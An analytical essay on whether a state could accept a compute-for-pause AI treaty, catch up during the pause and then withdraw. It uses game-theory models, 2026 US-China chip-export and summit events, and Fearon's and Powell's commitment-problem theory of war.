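# Compute-for-pause deals: could a state accept an AI pause, catch up and then leave?

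## What a compute-for-pause deal is, and where matters stand

A compute-for-pause deal is an agreement in which a state stops developing its most capable AI systems and in return receives computing power, or terms that let it catch up in computing power. The worry is that the country that is behind will sign, close the gap during the pause, then leave and race from a better position than it started in. The country that was ahead would have traded its advantage for a delay. The usual example has the United States as the leader and China as the follower, although a leader can also have reasons to leave. As of early December 2026, no government has publicly offered or signed such a deal.

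People outside government discuss the idea because a country that is behind seems unlikely to accept a plain freeze. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing would refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that left it "permanently in second place". They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. If they are right about Beijing, a pause has to offer China something, and compute is the obvious thing to offer. Another proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

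### Compute and the two gaps

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Frontier development means producing models more capable than any that exist, through large training runs and the many experiments that come before them. Serving a finished model to customers uses the same chips but does not produce a more capable model. A state could therefore pause frontier development and still have plenty of lawful uses for new chips.

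The compute gap is the difference in AI computing power between the leader and the follower. The capability gap is the difference in what their best systems can do, and analysts often measure it in months. If China's best model in December matches what American companies had in May, the capability gap is seven months.

The two gaps can be very different in size. *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes Chinese laboratories as having far less compute than their American rivals but models that are not far behind. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap in models to talent, smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

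Distillation illustrates why a treaty would trade in chips rather than ideas. Because a chip is a physical object, a government can license its sale, count it at delivery and withhold the next shipment, and the buyer cannot make more by copying it. A better training method can cross a border in a researcher's head or leak through a chatbot's answers, and nobody can count the methods a rival holds or recover them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Ideas may matter as much, but governments have fewer ways to control them.

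Anthropic adds that ideas depend on compute, since laboratories need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. If so, a follower that received chips during a pause could also use them to develop ideas, unless the agreement covered experiments too.

### Four forms of the deal

In a hypothetical case, the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and the leader's best models are eight months ahead.

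The most direct form is chips, or eased export controls, in return for a pause. Suppose the follower buys 40 units. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 2:1 and stays there after an exit, because the follower owns the hardware. The capability gap does not close while the pause holds, and it would widen if only the follower had stopped, but the follower gains the means to close it quickly later. A leader could limit the damage by fixing the ratio in advance. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes something similar for ordinary chip sales. It would peg the quality of exported chips to what China can make for itself, so that the American compute advantage stays roughly constant. A compute-for-pause deal could include the same peg.

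If the deal instead gives access to compute hosted abroad, the follower's developers rent 40 units in data centres on the leader's soil or in a third country. The compute gap closes by just as much, but only while the rental lasts. If the follower quits the pause, the host cuts off access and the follower is back to 10 units, though it keeps any models and research results it has taken home. The capability gap again stays open for as long as the follower honours the pause.

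A joint pause is harder to assess if both states stop frontier development but keep building data centres. Suppose they start with 100 and 10 units of compute. If each adds 50, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1 while the difference stays at 90. If each doubles its compute, the ratio stays at 10:1 and the difference grows to 180. Whether the compute gap closes depends on who builds faster and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. The ratio is probably the better guide to how fast each side could advance after the pause. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both sides come out able to train much larger models than when they went in.

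Under an equal ceiling, the treaty sets the same capability limit for everybody. The leader, already at the limit, waits while the follower advances to it, which takes about eight months in this example, or perhaps less if the follower can imitate the leader's methods. This closes the capability gap but not necessarily the compute gap. A ceiling on compute would instead close the compute gap first, and probably the capability gap some time later. An equal capability ceiling most fully addresses the complaint about permanent second place, but it also requires the most from the leader, which gives up its lead even if everyone complies. The blog Continuations suggests a cruder limit, a US-China agreement on additions to computing capacity. That would slow both countries but leave the compute gap unchanged, unless the follower were allowed to add more.

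### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of the temptation to break a bargain like this. Each of two players does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. In the table below, each state either pauses or races, and the numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

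| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. The United States therefore races. China reasons the same way, so each gets 2, though each would get 3 if both paused.

The conclusion depends heavily on this ranking, which is an assumption. A government that thought it might lose control of its own AI if it raced alone could rank the joint pause first. It would then want to pause as long as it trusted the other side to do the same, so the problem would be more about building that trust than about resisting the temptation to race.

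Repetition changes the game too. Treat the numbers as amounts instead of ranks, let the states choose again every round, and suppose that if either breaks the pause both race from then on. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the pause pays when

δ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from racing while the other side still pauses, and the denominator is the drop from that position to a race between both. If the follower gets enough chips to make a renewed race worth 2.5 to it instead of 2, the threshold rises to 1/1.5, or two thirds. The follower must then care more about the future to stay in the deal, because the punishment for leaving is milder. If the chips also make racing alone more attractive, as they probably would, the threshold rises further.

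The compute that persuades the follower to join can also weaken its reasons to stay. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise that one will later have reason to break. The repeated game also depends on there being a next round, but a breakout, a fast advance past the agreed limit, could settle the contest before the other side could respond.

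### Compute, capability and chip sales in 2026

The most quotable numbers come from Anthropic's paper, but Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls. The paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover new output by two firms, not everything each country has installed. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and, on the Chinese side, other domestic chipmakers and all imported or smuggled chips.

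Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, or about 92% of the two countries' combined total. The actual ratio is presumably lower, because smuggling and the rental of compute abroad continue.

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of China's in capability, though it called such estimates uncertain. It gave two scenarios for that lead in 2028. In one, the United States closes the loopholes, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match a 2028 American release until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Washington loosens chip controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and sell widely because they are cheaper.

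Easing chip controls, which is half of a compute-for-pause deal, is one of the steps that lead to the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper. But neither of the paper's scenarios includes a pause, so neither describes a China that has more chips and has stopped frontier training. Anthropic also thinks talks on AI safety go best when the American lead is large, which counts against any deal built on catching up. Goldstein and Salib also value leverage, but they do not expect China to sign anything that makes the lead permanent. A large lead may therefore bring China into talks, but China may still refuse to ratify a deal that preserves that lead.

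Washington has meanwhile been offering chips without asking for a pause. In December 2025, *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) criticized the Trump administration for opening sales while "getting little in return", and said China did not even want the chips. Later events fit the second claim fairly well. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. By July a US official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

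In late November, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's best. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said so in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China builds up its own chip industry. The AI Frontiers article, however, mentions reported orders for more than two million. Both may be right at different dates, or companies may want chips that their government would prefer they did without. Either way, a government that turns away H200s it could buy is unlikely to pause its AI programme to get them. A real offer would probably have to include newer chips or the machines that make them.

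US policy on hosted compute has moved in the opposite direction, towards tighter limits. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule instead. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the rule restricts chip exports to the overseas data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need US licences for advanced chips, while systems that online retailers and social media companies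 use are exempt. A deal based on hosted compute would have to allow, under supervision, access that Washington has just tried to block.

### The talks, and the calls to slow down

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 and signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

The push for a slowdown came from the companies. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk spoke up days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles including the profit motive, competition with China and resistance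 from Trump.

Amodei's plan was close to the reverse of a compute-for-pause deal. In the essay that set it out, Amodei asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's government dismissed the plan as fearmongering, The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported. That reaction is not surprising, since the plan would have slowed frontier AI development in America while tightening limits on China's compute. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei has since restated his terms for a full stop, which he would support only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

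Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue, with a session due by November. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as saying that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A pause with inspections would need much of the global governance that Kratsios was ruling out.

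In November Bessent said the dialogue aimed for shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That widens a promise Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's published remarks do not mention one, so it would be unwise to rely on that report. Bessent did say that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which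 is hard to reconcile with waiting at an equal ceiling.

Chip controls remained in dispute after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

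## The catch-up-and-exit argument, premise by premise

The case against a compute-for-pause deal rests on a prediction about how the state that is behind would use it. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, makes this prediction in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that if Washington loosened its chip controls and let China catch up, it would have to hope that China kept the agreement and did not use its new capabilities against the United States. China could cheat while staying in the agreement, or it could leave, and measures against one do little to prevent the other.

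### What counts as catch-up and exit

A state carries out catch-up and exit when it joins a pause, closes some or all of the gap during it, and then openly leaves before the agreed end because its better position has made racing worth more to it than staying. The reason for leaving is the most important part of this definition. A departure doesn't count if the state would have left even if it were still as far behind as when it signed.

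In a covert breach, the state stays in the treaty and secretly continues the work it promised to stop. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, do not separate this worry from others. They say China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and also because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Neither involves leaving the treaty. Cheating is covert breach, but even a government that broke no rule could be tempted by the gain from the leader's delay, if the treaty let it advance to the same ceiling as the leader.

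Inspectors who counted every chip correctly would stop cheating, but they could not stop a follower from obeying for three years and then giving notice that it was leaving. Friedman argues more generally in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an obligation, but not why the state should keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change.

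*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates the two dangers separately. It gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years, and puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20%. These are personal estimates. The 50% covers every kind of breakdown, and the share due to catch-up and exit is unknown.

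A state may also withdraw lawfully for reasons unrelated to catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to train models at the treaty's limit, so that members need to advance again to stay ahead of it. A follower that left for that reason would leave without having caught up. On paper, though, its withdrawal could look identical to that of a follower that wanted to race, which would use the same withdrawal clause, give the same notice and probably cite the same "extraordinary events".

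A treaty could leave out an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party to a treaty without exit terms cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. A follower could hardly plead that it had caught up, since the deal is meant to bring that about. The leader would have the better legal case, though that may be of little use against a rival that has just caught up.

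Refusing to renew is different again, because a follower that has caught up and declines an extension has kept its whole promise. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization works out when the limits can safely rise. If the parties cannot agree on the organization's conditions, they extend by two years or let the agreement end. If it ends, the leader may be just as badly off, but it knew the expiry date when it signed and can plan to restart on the same day.

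A state that leaves because it thinks the pause has done its job is harder to classify. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) relays questions from the AI policy analyst Dean Ball about what a US-China pause would have to achieve, who would decide that it had, and what would happen if only one party thought so. A follower that has reached parity has an obvious motive to decide that AI is now safe enough, but it might also sincerely believe so. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would settle such disputes only through the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would improve on the status quo. That may be true, but there would still be nobody to rule on whether an exit was honest.

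A leader also cannot protect itself just by working out whether the follower's negotiators are honest. Suppose the follower's government signs in good faith and its laboratories draw level over two years. A new government then takes office and quits, much as the United States has twice left the Paris climate agreement under Donald Trump. Whether this is catch-up and exit depends on what the new government would have done if the follower were still eight months behind. If it dislikes the pause so much that it would have left anyway, the state's interests have changed, and the catch-up only made the departure more harmful. If it would have stayed, and leaves only because the follower has drawn level, this is catch-up and exit even though nobody planned it.

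### The premises

The argument against the deal needs five things to be true:

1. The gap closes under the deal.
2. The gain survives exit.
3. Racing from near parity beats staying.
4. The leader cannot answer in time.
5. The leader foresees this and refuses.

If the leader fails to foresee the exit but the other four premises hold, it signs the deal and loses its advantage. If all five hold, the leader refuses to sign, and both governments lose a pause they might have preferred to a race. The warnings from McGuire and from Dodge and Hochberg are about the first outcome, but a leader that has read them is more likely to refuse the deal and lose the pause.

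### Does the gap close?

A follower closes the capability gap if the rules let it advance while the leader waits, as an equal ceiling would. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long this takes. The follower's progress has two parts: its own research, at speed a, and diffusion, meaning ideas it picks up from the leader, which close a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts and a stays constant, the follower draws level after

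T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Diffusion slows as the follower runs out of things to copy, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. That case also lets research speed up as compute and models improve, so the formula only approximates it. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but still starts six months behind, it needs 4.4 months. The inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than from measurements of China, but the difference between 12 months and 4.4 gives some idea of how much the chips in such a deal could help the follower catch up.

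If both sides freeze, only the compute gap can close, and terms that hold the ratio of compute constant would make the premise false.

The premise is also weaker if the gap is closing anyway. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening export controls. McGuire puts it at eight months and thinks that much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. McGuire's eight months is probably nearer the truth for frontier capability, because Asia Society draws partly on which models customers use most, and that depends on price as well as ability. But if Asia Society is right that the gap is shrinking, the leader would be trading away what remains of a lead it was going to lose.

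### Does the gain survive exit?

A state that left the deal would lose its rented chips, and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes a way to make owned chips temporary too, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them from China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own centres so that the other could not seize them. Both would then fall back on an agreed stock of stored chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

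Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could invite seizure, sabotage or a rush to destroy them during a false alarm. Even if the scheme works, it restores the old compute gap but the follower keeps what it has learned. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public, so that dozens of companies can reach the frontier. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that, with research this open, about 38% of capability progress would leak in a form that a covert project could use. A state that left the deal openly would presumably have at least as much. Destroying chips can therefore make the premise false for compute while leaving it largely true for knowledge.

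### Does racing from near parity beat staying?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth less, depending on how much the winner's advantage matters. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which can be larger than 1. When C is low and the states are close to parity, both racing is the only stable outcome, because a little corner-cutting can decide who wins. With a wider gap, the leader can prefer to pause while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it, which the paper calls Subversion. When C is high enough, both prefer to pause.

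Closing the gap can therefore lead both sides to want to race, where before only the follower did. A high enough C prevents this, and so, up to a point, does a small advantage for the winner. Asia Society says that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors can copy what the winner builds, which is a reason to expect the advantage to be small. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. These are fairly weak evidence of what a state's leaders would do if they discovered they had caught up.

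In Gan's game, parity alone does not give a state reason to leave a pause. The two states have equal stakes in a contested race, and each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond. A state that leaves and meets a response drops from 2.5 to 1.0, so it leaves only if it expects no response in time. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Still, the game shows that the claim that a state gains by racing at parity differs from the weaker claim that it gains if nobody responds. Sceptics of a deal often need only the weaker claim.

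The compute that accumulates during a pause makes leaving both more tempting and more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using all the software techniques the treaty had banned, and might have superintelligence within a week. A state that fears a rival will do this has a reason to do it first. But a race that fast is also more dangerous for the state that starts it. As the stockpile grew, leaving would become more attractive to a government that mainly feared its rival and less attractive to one that mainly feared losing control of its AI.

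### Can the leader answer in time?

If a state leaves the pause openly, the leader at least knows it has left. The leader then needs enough time to restart and recover its earlier odds of winning before the race is decided. The time available depends on how much compute both sides have built up.

One of Gan's results is reassuring about this. If a follower advances secretly from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits out the whole period, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It does so in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Its breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead for something, such as an attack or an ultimatum.

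But a compute-for-pause deal would raise that 13%. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so five times the chips would bring the follower to about 29% of the leader's pace. That is still slow, which suggests that a moderate sale of chips would not necessarily undermine the pause, though equal compute would remove the follower's handicap completely.

The leader also has to be willing to restart if the follower leaves. In Gan's game, it does so only if the control it would recover outweighs the extra cost and the extra danger. With the payoffs above it does, by 1.2 to 0.8. Gan then tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At those risks the leader would rather not restart, and its threat to do so becomes believable only after about six months of safety research.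 Fear of catastrophe discourages a follower from leaving, but it also makes the leader's threat less believable, which partly offsets that effect.

Treaty terms can lengthen the time available. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about that long. *AI breakout time* suggests setting the capability limit according to how long a skilled team would need to break out from it. Either term could make the premise false if the leader used the time to restart rather than negotiate.

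### Would the leader foresee this and refuse?

Friedman argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to repel Washington. McGuire would in effect refuse a deal on these grounds, preferring maximum pressure through export controls. By Friedman's account, even the AI Futures Project gives Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

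A leader might foresee the danger and still sign. It might fear a race more than losing one, have good reason to think the follower would stay after catching up, or expect to lose its lead anyway. On a point related to the last of these, one of Plan A's authors argues in reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China were catching up on its own, its interest in an agreement would weaken and America's would grow.

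### A worked example

Suppose a state values catastrophe at 0, losing the race safely at 2 and winning it safely at 10. Racing is then worth (1 − p)(2 + 8q) to that state, where p is the chance of catastrophe and q is the state's chance of winning. Gan's payoffs have a similar form, with costs subtracted. The follower's q is 0.2 now and 0.5 once it has caught up, and the leader's q is 1 minus the follower's. A pause that lasts is worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the follower. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

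| | Leader, p = 0.3 | Follower, p = 0.3 | Leader, p = 0.4 | Follower, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race now | 5.88 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 2.16 |
| Both keep the pause | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Follower catches up, then leaves | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If p = 0.3, the follower gets 0.7 × (2 + 1.6) = 2.52 by racing now. If it signs, it gets 4 by staying and 0.7 × (2 + 4) = 4.2 by catching up and leaving, so it leaves. The leader can foresee this and refuses to sign, because signing would reduce its payoff from 5.88 to 4.2. Both then race, although a kept pause would have given each of them more. This can happen without either state being dishonest. It is a commitment problem of the kind that the political scientist Robert Powell analysed for shifts in power generally.

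At p = 0.4, the same follower would get only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 from leaving and 4 from staying, so it stays. The leader then signs, because it gets 6 from the deal and would get only 5.04 from racing. The deal that fails at p = 0.3 therefore works at p = 0.4.

The follower's choice switches at p = 1/3, where leaving and staying are worth the same to it. Below about p = 0.29, the leader would rather race than accept even a pause it knew would last, so a credible promise from the follower would not secure a deal. The commitment problem exists only between those two values, a narrow range whose width depends on the payoffs chosen. If the follower valued a kept pause at 3 instead of 4, the range would extend up to p = 0.5.

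At p = 0.3, either of two changes would make the follower stay. The first is a penalty for leaving. Leaving is worth 4.2 and staying is worth 4, so any penalty above 0.2 is enough, which is only 2% of the value of a safe victory. Lost chip deliveries, sanctions or destroyed data centres might each impose a penalty that large. The second is a limit on how far the follower catches up. Staying beats leaving when 0.7 × (2 + 8q) is less than 4, which means q below about 0.46. At q = 0.45, for example, leaving would be worth 3.92, so the follower would stay.

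Limiting the catch-up might make the pause worth less to a follower whose government resents second place. The arithmetic leaves this out, since it fixes the value of the pause to the follower at 4 wherever the follower ends up. If the follower valued the pause at 3.5, the safe limit on q would fall from 0.46 to about 0.38, and that tighter limit might lower the value again. The follower would still sign for anything better than 2.52, but each cut in the limit could give it less reason to stay and so require another cut.

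To apply the example to the change of government, suppose p = 0.3 and the new government values the pause at 3. In its predecessor's original position, where racing was worth 2.52, it would have stayed in the pause. At parity, racing is worth 4.2, so it leaves, and this is catch-up and exit. If it values the pause at only 2, it would have left from either position, so it leaves because the state's interests have changed. The leading state ends up with 4.2 in both cases.

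A leader that cannot predict such changes has to estimate the chance that the follower will leave. At p = 0.3, the leader gains 0.12 if the follower stays and loses 1.68 if it leaves, so the leader should sign only if it puts the chance of exit below about 7%. At p = 0.4, it can accept a chance of up to 40%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 50% chance of breakdown within ten years, which is above both limits, although many breakdowns would come late or would leave the follower well short of parity.

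The two governments may also disagree about p. Suppose the leader believes it is 0.4 and the follower privately believes it is 0.3. If the leader assumes the follower shares its estimate, the leader will sign and the follower will leave. A follower that wants the chips therefore has good reason to exaggerate its fear.

In the example, the game ends with racing, so the states can't later punish the exit or sign a new agreement. If they could negotiate again, a leader could threaten to refuse every future deal, which would make leaving less attractive. But a follower might also leave, make some progress and ask to rejoin.

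The example also holds p fixed, but a real pause would change it. If safety research during the pause cut p from 0.3 to 0.2, leaving from parity would be worth 4.8 to the follower instead of 4.2, so a pause that made AI safer would also make leaving more tempting. If stockpiled compute raised p to 0.4 instead, leaving would be worth 3.6 and the follower would stay, though both states would be worse off if the pause collapsed for some other reason.

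## Why a state that is gaining power cannot easily bind itself

In the worked example, a follower can sign in good faith, catch up, and then find that leaving is worth more than staying. Political scientists developed the theory behind this result to explain wars. Its classic statement, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. War is destructive, so two states should both prefer a settlement that gives each of them roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction.

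Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes war in this way, as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they might have reached. It says this view now dominates the field's textbooks.

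Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a settlement. They may bluff about strength or resolve that the other side cannot observe. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both see a settlement they prefer but cannot trust each other to keep it.

An AI race raises the same puzzle, because it wastes value by risking a catastrophe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to war itself and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. If a compute-for-pause deal fails, the costly result is more likely to be a race than a war, but the same argument applies.

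### Preventive action by a declining state

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The rising state would win a war with probability q₁ today and with a higher probability, q₂, from tomorrow onwards.

From tomorrow, the rising state will demand as much as the declining state would give up rather than fight. It may promise today to ask for less, but nobody can enforce that promise. The most it can do is concede everything today, before it gets stronger. Even that is not enough, and the declining state fights at once, if

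δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here δ is the weight on the next period, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and c is the declining state's cost of war. If δ is 0.9 and c equals one period's full benefits, the right-hand side is only 0.01. A rise in the rising state's chance of winning from 30% to 35% is then enough to cause a war. This is a harsh case, because Fearon lets the rising state make all the demands.

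The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other is stronger, not a later attack. The problem does not depend on greed or suspicion, since both states in the model understand each other's motives perfectly. An American president could be sure that China would never use AI to attack the United States and still refuse a deal, because of what China could demand once it reached parity.

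The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight today. The leading state in an AI pause would be in a similar situation if it could bind itself to restart its AI programme on the day the follower left the pause.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but once it was stronger it would have had every reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself. The same seems true of AI. A coming shift in power makes a leader more willing to take risks,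 but other factors also affect whether the leader takes them.

The mildest preventive action for a state that leads in AI is to refuse the deal and tighten export controls, as McGuire recommends. The state could also race while it is still ahead or, at the extreme, sabotage or attack the follower's data centres.

### How large a shift an agreement can survive

A more general condition for failure comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 per period, and neither can bind its future self. Either can use its power to lock in an expected share, for example by going to war, but doing so destroys part of the total. Agreement is sure to fail if

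δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each can secure at time t by using its power, and M₁(t+1) is what the rising state will be able to secure one period later. B is the present value of everything there is to divide. It equals 1/(1 − δ), where δ is again the weight on the next period. The left-hand side is the rising state's gain in power. The right-hand side is the surplus from agreement, which is what remains after each state has received as much as it could get alone.

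The condition follows from what the rising state can credibly offer. In the next period, that state will not accept less than M₁(t+1), because it could get that much by using its power. So the most it can offer now is all of today's benefits plus whatever remains of future benefits after it takes M₁(t+1). If that total is less than M₂(t), the declining state does better by acting now.

For very patient states in Fearon's territorial example, an agreement breaks down when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. The more fighting destroys, the larger the shift needed to break the agreement. The shift must exceed about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys 10% of the benefits, and 25 points if it destroys 20%.

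In the worked example, racing replaces war. A lasting pause is worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the follower, so B is 10. The example has no discounting, so δ is 1.

| | Catastrophe risk p = 0.3 | Catastrophe risk p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's gain in power | 4.2 − 2.52 = 1.68 | 3.6 − 2.16 = 1.44 |
| Surplus from pausing | 10 − (2.52 + 5.88) = 1.6 | 10 − (2.16 + 5.04) = 2.8 |
| Result | Agreement fails | Agreement is possible |

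At p = 0.3, the follower needs at least 4.2 to stay, which leaves at most 5.8 for the leader. The leader can get 5.88 by racing now, so no division of the pause's benefits satisfies both, although the shortfall is only 0.08.

Under Powell's condition, the states can share the benefits in any proportion, whereas the original example fixed the shares at 6 and 4. At p = 0.32, a follower with a share of 4 would leave, because leaving is worth 4.08, but shares of 5.9 and 4.1 would keep both states in. At p = 0.2, shares of 7 and 3 would give both states more than racing, but the follower could get 4.8 by catching up and leaving. With flexible shares, the commitment problem exists from about p = 0.17 to p = 0.31, a much wider range than with fixed shares.

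The follower could also make up the missing 0.08 by giving the leader something before catching up, perhaps a trade concession. This would work because the follower could not take the concession back by leaving. In Powell's theory, a state that is still weak but rising is supposed to compensate the stronger state for its restraint. In a compute-for-pause deal, the leader instead compensates the follower, and does so with chips, which make the shift in power larger.

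Powell applies the same condition to first-strike advantages. A state that does not attack today gives its rival the chance to attack first tomorrow, which is a shift in power even if neither side has acquired new weapons. Near the end of a long pause, a state that stayed in for another month would likewise give its rival a month in which to leave first.

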